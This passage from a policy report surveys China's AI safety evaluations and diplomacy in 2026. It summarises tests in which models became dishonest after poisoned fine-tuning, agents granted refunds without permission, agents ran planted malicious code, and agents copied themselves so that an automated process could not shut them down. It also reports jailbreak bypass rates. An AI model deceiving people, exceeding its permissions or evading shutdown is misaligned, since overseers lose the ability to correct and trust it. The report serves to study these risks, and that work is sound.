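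They also tried a defence in which one agent attacks a system and another repairs it, over several rounds. By the fifth round, the defender had fixed 90 percent of the flaws without interrupting the service. Agents that cooperated instead of competing disrupted the service in up to 60 percent of cases.

**Persuasion.** The models tried to change another AI model's opinion or vote through conversation, and each succeeded more than half the time. The researchers found that language models are too easily swayed by rhetoric, which explains part of this success, so the figures are poor evidence of how well the same models would persuade people. Extra training reduced the average shift in two older Qwen models' opinions by 62 and 49 percent.

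**Deception.** To study how a model becomes dishonest, the researchers retrained four open models, three of them Chinese, on ordinary examples mixed with some bad medical advice. They compared what each model appeared to believe when asked neutrally with what it said under pressure. Even when only 1 percent of the examples were bad, the dishonesty rate rose by about 30 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 in Seed-OSS-36B. Cleaner data reduced the effect but did not remove it. A developer could therefore make a model less honest by accident, but the experiment did not measure how often the released versions deceive people.

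**Agents that change themselves.** Some agents store past successes and reuse them, which can lead to unsafe behavior. An agent that earned good ratings by granting refunds, for example, may start granting them without permission. The researchers gave 11 models such memories in 40 test cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In customer service, the share of unsafe responses rose from 0–10 percent to 90–100 percent for ten of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any field. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain because there were so few cases and another AI model judged the responses.

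The agents also looked for software online and found code in which the researchers had planted malicious instructions. Without a reminder to treat outside code as unsafe, all 11 models used the code in more than 80 percent of cases. The reminder worked well for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, but Grok-4 and all six Chinese models tested with it still used the code at least 60 percent of the time. This is the report's clearest gap between Chinese and leading American models, and it is directly relevant to products like OpenClaw.

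A separate test of OpenClaw had a more reassuring result. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own core instructions while there. The researchers then gave four Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, the instructions that a MiniMax agent had rewritten, and tried 30 attacks on each. Fewer attacks succeeded than before the rewrite. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate fell from 23 to 13 percent. But many popular Moltbook posts were about security, so the agents may have picked up good advice there, and a forum with bad advice could have the opposite effect.

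**Self-replication.** For this test, the researchers used 21 model variants from 2025 or earlier and none of the 13 newer models. Each variant ran as an agent tasked with keeping a service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of the agent. Most variants started new copies, but only seven ever set up a separate copy that the process would not shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 percent of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed to do so and created the most surplus copies. Because the agents were pursuing an assigned goal, the test shows that some could copy themselves to achieve it, but gives little reason to think they would do so unprompted.

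### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT tests models with official backing that Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers lack, but it usually doesn't name the models behind its scores. Its July 2025 test of coding models is the best baseline for its work in 2026. Of the 15 models tested, nine were Alibaba's, four Zhipu's and two DeepSeek's, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. CAICT rated 11 of the models as medium or high risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable".

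Concordia AI summarised the detailed figures, which were worse than "medium" suggests. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced techniques to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.

On 10 February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. It kept the earlier tests of content, resistance to attack and applications, and added three dimensions:

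- frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
- the safety of agents and the platforms that run them.

The first version, from April 2024, had already included tests for a desire for power and for hostility to humanity. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, the update CAICT published a year later covered only hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact. Ding took this as a sign that the programme was shrinking, but later wrote that he had overlooked the coding tests. Even counting those, CAICT published much less in 2025 than its original plan covered.

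The new benchmark had a similar gap. CAICT's results for the first quarter of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For the first half of the year, CAICT announced tests for only some of the benchmark's risks, and Concordia AI could not tell when the rest would be tested. The tests that ChinAI highlighted in the announcement cover coding models, development platforms, smartphones and security automation, and none is clearly about deception or loss of control.

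Companies register for these tests, which CAICT scheduled for June and July, and receive certificates afterwards. A developer that expects a poor result can choose not to register. Anonymity may help persuade companies to take part, but it limits what the results can prove. CAICT reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 percent under attack. This is good evidence that the weakness exists, but without the model's name, customers cannot avoid it and outsiders cannot check whether its developer has fixed it.

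### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares developers by name. Its report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

The platform uses two kinds of score. A capability score measures how well a model performs tasks that could contribute to harm, such as finding software flaws or correcting errors in a biology protocol. A safety score measures how well it refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and answers honestly. Concordia AI combines the scores into a risk index for each of the four fields it monitors. The index is high when a model has high capability and weak safeguards, so it can rise as the model becomes more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same.

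Loss of control is the hardest of the four to measure. The platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, treated dishonesty as an early warning sign, since a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or plans. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on the honesty test, and 30 percent scored below 50. "Stagnation" therefore means that models improved little on indirect tests of this kind, not that any model had escaped control.

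The improvement in misuse safeguards had some precedent in the 2025 report, where the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. But only 40 percent of all models refused more than 80 percent of the harmful requests in one biology test. Refusals also offer less protection when a model is open, because users can retrain it to comply.

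The trend did not last. In August 2026, after launching a second version of the platform, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### Do Chinese developers treat safety as compliance?

Critics argue that Chinese developers work on safety mainly to satisfy regulators. In a November 2025 report cited by Concordia AI, CAICT provided some of the evidence, observing that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, whereas Chinese tests focus more on domestic laws, policies and values. In an interview quoted by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law said that Chinese rules do not require developers of frontier models to attack their own systems regularly to find faults. She said the rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government.

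Outside grades are a limited guide to developers' safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the edition current during the quarter, criticised companies across the industry for lacking independent oversight and measurable thresholds. In the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and none earned more than a C- for existential safety. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, nor did xAI or France's Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied largely on public documents, so a company that doesn't publish its safety work is likely to get a low grade. The institute also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk.

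The pledges and tests are the strongest evidence against the critics. Thirteen companies signed commitments on agents though no binding rule required it, and CAICT added deception and loss of control to its benchmark, though the standard for filing a chatbot covers neither. But most of this work came from laboratories, institutes and industry bodies. It shows that Chinese institutions take frontier risk seriously, but provides much less evidence about the companies that build the models.

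Stronger evidence about companies came later in 2026. In September, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In October, it reported a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi. DeepSeek went further and commissioned an outside test of its model, which Concordia AI published in November as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

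## China at the India summit and in other international forums

Most of China's AI diplomacy in the quarter took place in February 2026. A vice minister spoke at a global summit in New Delhi, two Chinese scientists joined a new United Nations panel, and Chinese experts discussed AI crises with Western counterparts in Munich. China and the United States had last held official talks on AI in May 2024 and did not resume them until after the quarter.

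### The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in the week of 16 February. It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits, after Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. Delegates came from more than 100 countries, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS.

Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and spoke at the plenary session on 19 February. He presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, and offered support for AI development in the Global South. Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance published a summary, which it credits to Chen's ministry (I-AIIG, 2026). In that summary, Chen acknowledged that AI brings "risks and challenges" but did not name any. He also praised open-source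 AI and promoted the World AI Conference, to be held in Shanghai in July.

Officials from the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the Chinese embassy also attended. Liang Zheng, I-AIIG's vice dean, was the Chinese expert in the working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency". He took part in several rounds of preparation and made recommendations on the group's results and the summit's final documents. The final Declaration's passage on this theme is about energy-efficient AI, so the group probably did little work on dangerous models. His colleague Wang Jingyu joined a side event on frontier AI safety that AI Safety Connect and the Brookings Institution co-hosted.

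### What China endorsed

China endorsed the summit's main document, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. Reports give different numbers of endorsers because governments kept joining. India announced 88 endorsers (86 countries and two international organisations) on 21 February, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the full text has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund.

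The Declaration commits its endorsers to almost nothing. They "take note of" a series of voluntary projects, including a charter on access to AI resources and a network of scientific institutions. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. They remain "committed" only to their "shared aspirations". The text does not contain the words "frontier" or "risk", whereas the Bletchley and Seoul declarations dealt with frontier AI directly.

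An endorsement reveals little because the text requires so little. The United States also endorsed it, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had rejected global governance of AI in his speech. China's signature and Chen's speech are good evidence that Beijing wanted to present itself as believing all countries should share in AI and govern it together, but not of how Chinese ministries or laboratories behave, since neither the text nor the speech contains an obligation that anyone could check.

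Companies at the summit made separate promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), they promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages and cultural settings. The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists eleven participants, none of them Chinese. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Indian developers. The list may be incomplete, but a Chinese signatory would have been unusual enough to attract attention.

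Their absence is weak evidence about their approach to safety, because the commitments barely address severe risks. The much more demanding Seoul commitments of 2024 required companies to set a threshold for intolerable risk and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below it. The Chinese companies that signed them had not fulfilled them by October 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and many foreign signatories had a patchy record as well.

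### Why China was quieter than in Paris

IAPS found China "noticeably more muted" in New Delhi than at the Paris summit a year earlier. China sent a smaller delegation, made fewer announcements and mostly repeated past positions. In Paris, Chinese institutions had launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

The simplest explanation is the Chinese New Year holiday, which coincided with the summit and could well account for the size of the delegation. It explains the content of Chen's speech less convincingly, since a vice minister who attended despite the holiday could still have announced something.

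IAPS also cites reports from before the summit that China wanted to observe and learn without dominating the conversation. This is somewhat plausible given China's relations with India, since a large Chinese announcement could have upstaged the host. NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy* reports that India's consul general in Shanghai linked China's attendance to warmer ties since Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit in August 2025.

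A third possibility is that Beijing preferred other venues. In May, Chen told a meeting at UN headquarters that China promotes AI governance within the UN framework, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026). But China had the same preference in 2025 and still took a prominent part in the Paris summit, which was not a UN event either.

Since Paris, China had gained a project of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which was to be based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Beijing may have been saving its news for the signing, when Xi himself spoke. But Chen did not mention WAICO in New Delhi, where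 a government looking for members might have been expected to promote it to an audience from 100 countries. The holiday and the plans for Shanghai together seem the most likely explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### CnAISDA

The body launched in Paris was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Other countries' AI safety institutes are government-backed organisations that work to reduce AI risks, and the British and American ones test models themselves. CnAISDA has no such testing role and no regulatory power. It is a coalition of existing institutions, and its Chinese name calls it a "network", not an association. I-AIIG lists these founding members:

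- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another MIIT body.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. Because CnAISDA was set up as a network, the government did not have to choose one institution over its rivals, and China could join international discussions of frontier risk without placing new requirements on its own developers. Members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory test models under their own names.

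CnAISDA's leaders have more influence than its structure suggests. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. But according to AI Frontiers, in October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget and no website in Chinese. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had confirmed that the government backed it, but their exact relationship remained unclear.

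There is very little public record of CnAISDA's work between January and March 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter on the quarter does not mention it, and neither does I-AIIG's report on the New Delhi summit, even though I-AIIG is part of the university where CnAISDA has its address. The network may have worked in private, and two of its leaders, Zhou Bowen and CAICT's Wei Kai, took leadership posts in TC260's AI safety working group in March. Singer and colleagues had predicted that CnAISDA would matter mainly by raising the standing of such people. The appointments fit that prediction, though both men already held senior posts.

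CnAISDA was more visible at the World AI Conference in July. It had hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety in 2025, and on 18 July 2026 it organised a closed workshop on testing and standards for frontier AI. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from the United States, Britain, India and Singapore, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Yao named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks. Participants discussed how countries might recognise each other's safety standards, an idea that Zhou had raised in March. I-AIIG, a co-host, reported no agreement or joint test, so the workshop is evidence that CnAISDA can bring people together, but of little else.

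### The UN scientific panel

On 12 February, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Two of the members are Chinese:

- Song Haitao heads the AI research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He has worked on national standards for AI in robots and argued for including the Global South in AI governance.
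- Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud and directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institution set up by the Zhejiang provincial government. In 2024 he signed a declaration that urged countries to cooperate on AI safety risks.

Concordia AI describes both as focused on applications, capacity-building and institutions, though Wang has also argued that countries should discuss AI development within a framework of risk. Both serve in a personal capacity, so their views are not formally China's.

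The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative, who had asked for the recorded vote, called the panel and a related UN dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). China voted in favour, and its representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue".

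This vote is better evidence of China's position than the New Delhi Declaration because governments had to choose a side in it. It shows that China and Washington disagreed over whether the UN should have a role in AI. It does not show that China wanted the panel to focus on frontier risk, and the request about capacity-building suggests that China did not. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July.

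### The International AI Safety Report

China also took part in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February under a mandate from the Bletchley summit. They narrowed its scope to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work.

China, unlike the United States, was one of 29 countries that nominated a representative to the report's advisory panel. Two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. In a lecture published in March, Zhang warned that the threat of people using AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks had risen from "low" to "medium".

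The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, so taking part did not imply agreement with the report, which does not necessarily represent the views of any government. The report's 18 industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and South Korea's Naver but no Chinese companies. But in May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading think tank in China's foreign policy establishment, cited the report in an essay arguing that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue.

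In March, the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation that CNCERT helped to found, was drafting the first of its planned annual reports on frontier AI safety and governance. It intended to release the findings at its summit in Wuzhen later in the year.

### Munich and the talks with the United States

Official talks between China and the United States in May 2024 led to an agreement later that year on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The two governments then held no formal discussions of AI risks for two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. That left unofficial "Track II" meetings, where experts and former officials can test ideas but cannot commit their governments.

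One such meeting, held alongside the Munich Security Conference in February, covered how to prepare for and manage crises caused by advanced AI. Concordia AI organised it with two Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and two groups at Oxford.

The organisers did not report any conclusions, but Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who attended several AI events in Munich between 10 and 13 February, described the wider discussion. In *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*, Jiang (2026) wrote that European and American experts worried most about terrorists and other non-state groups misusing AI, and about open-source models in particular. They proposed direct channels between governments for use in a crisis. Nobody had settled who should lead the response, whom to notify, how quickly, or what information to share.

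Jiang also acknowledged, with unusual frankness, that some Chinese developers had released models without publishing safety evaluations, which he said put "stakeholders at a disadvantage" in debates abroad. This disadvantage gives China's diplomats and scholars a practical reason to want more openness from its companies, whatever they think of AI's risks.

Two well-connected Chinese experts publicly called for cooperation. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, asked for official talks on AI to resume. In Munich, Fu Ying, a former official, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Their appeals were not government policy, but they suggest that Beijing did not object to cooperation. Unofficial exchanges continued on 10 March, when the Safe AI Forum and research centres in China held a workshop on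 governing advanced AI (Zhong, 2026, *Global AI Governance Workshop*).

When Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, the same concern Jiang had heard in Munich. Delegations discussed AI alongside trade in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). By November, the two governments were planning to share testing methods and open a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), published before a Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen.
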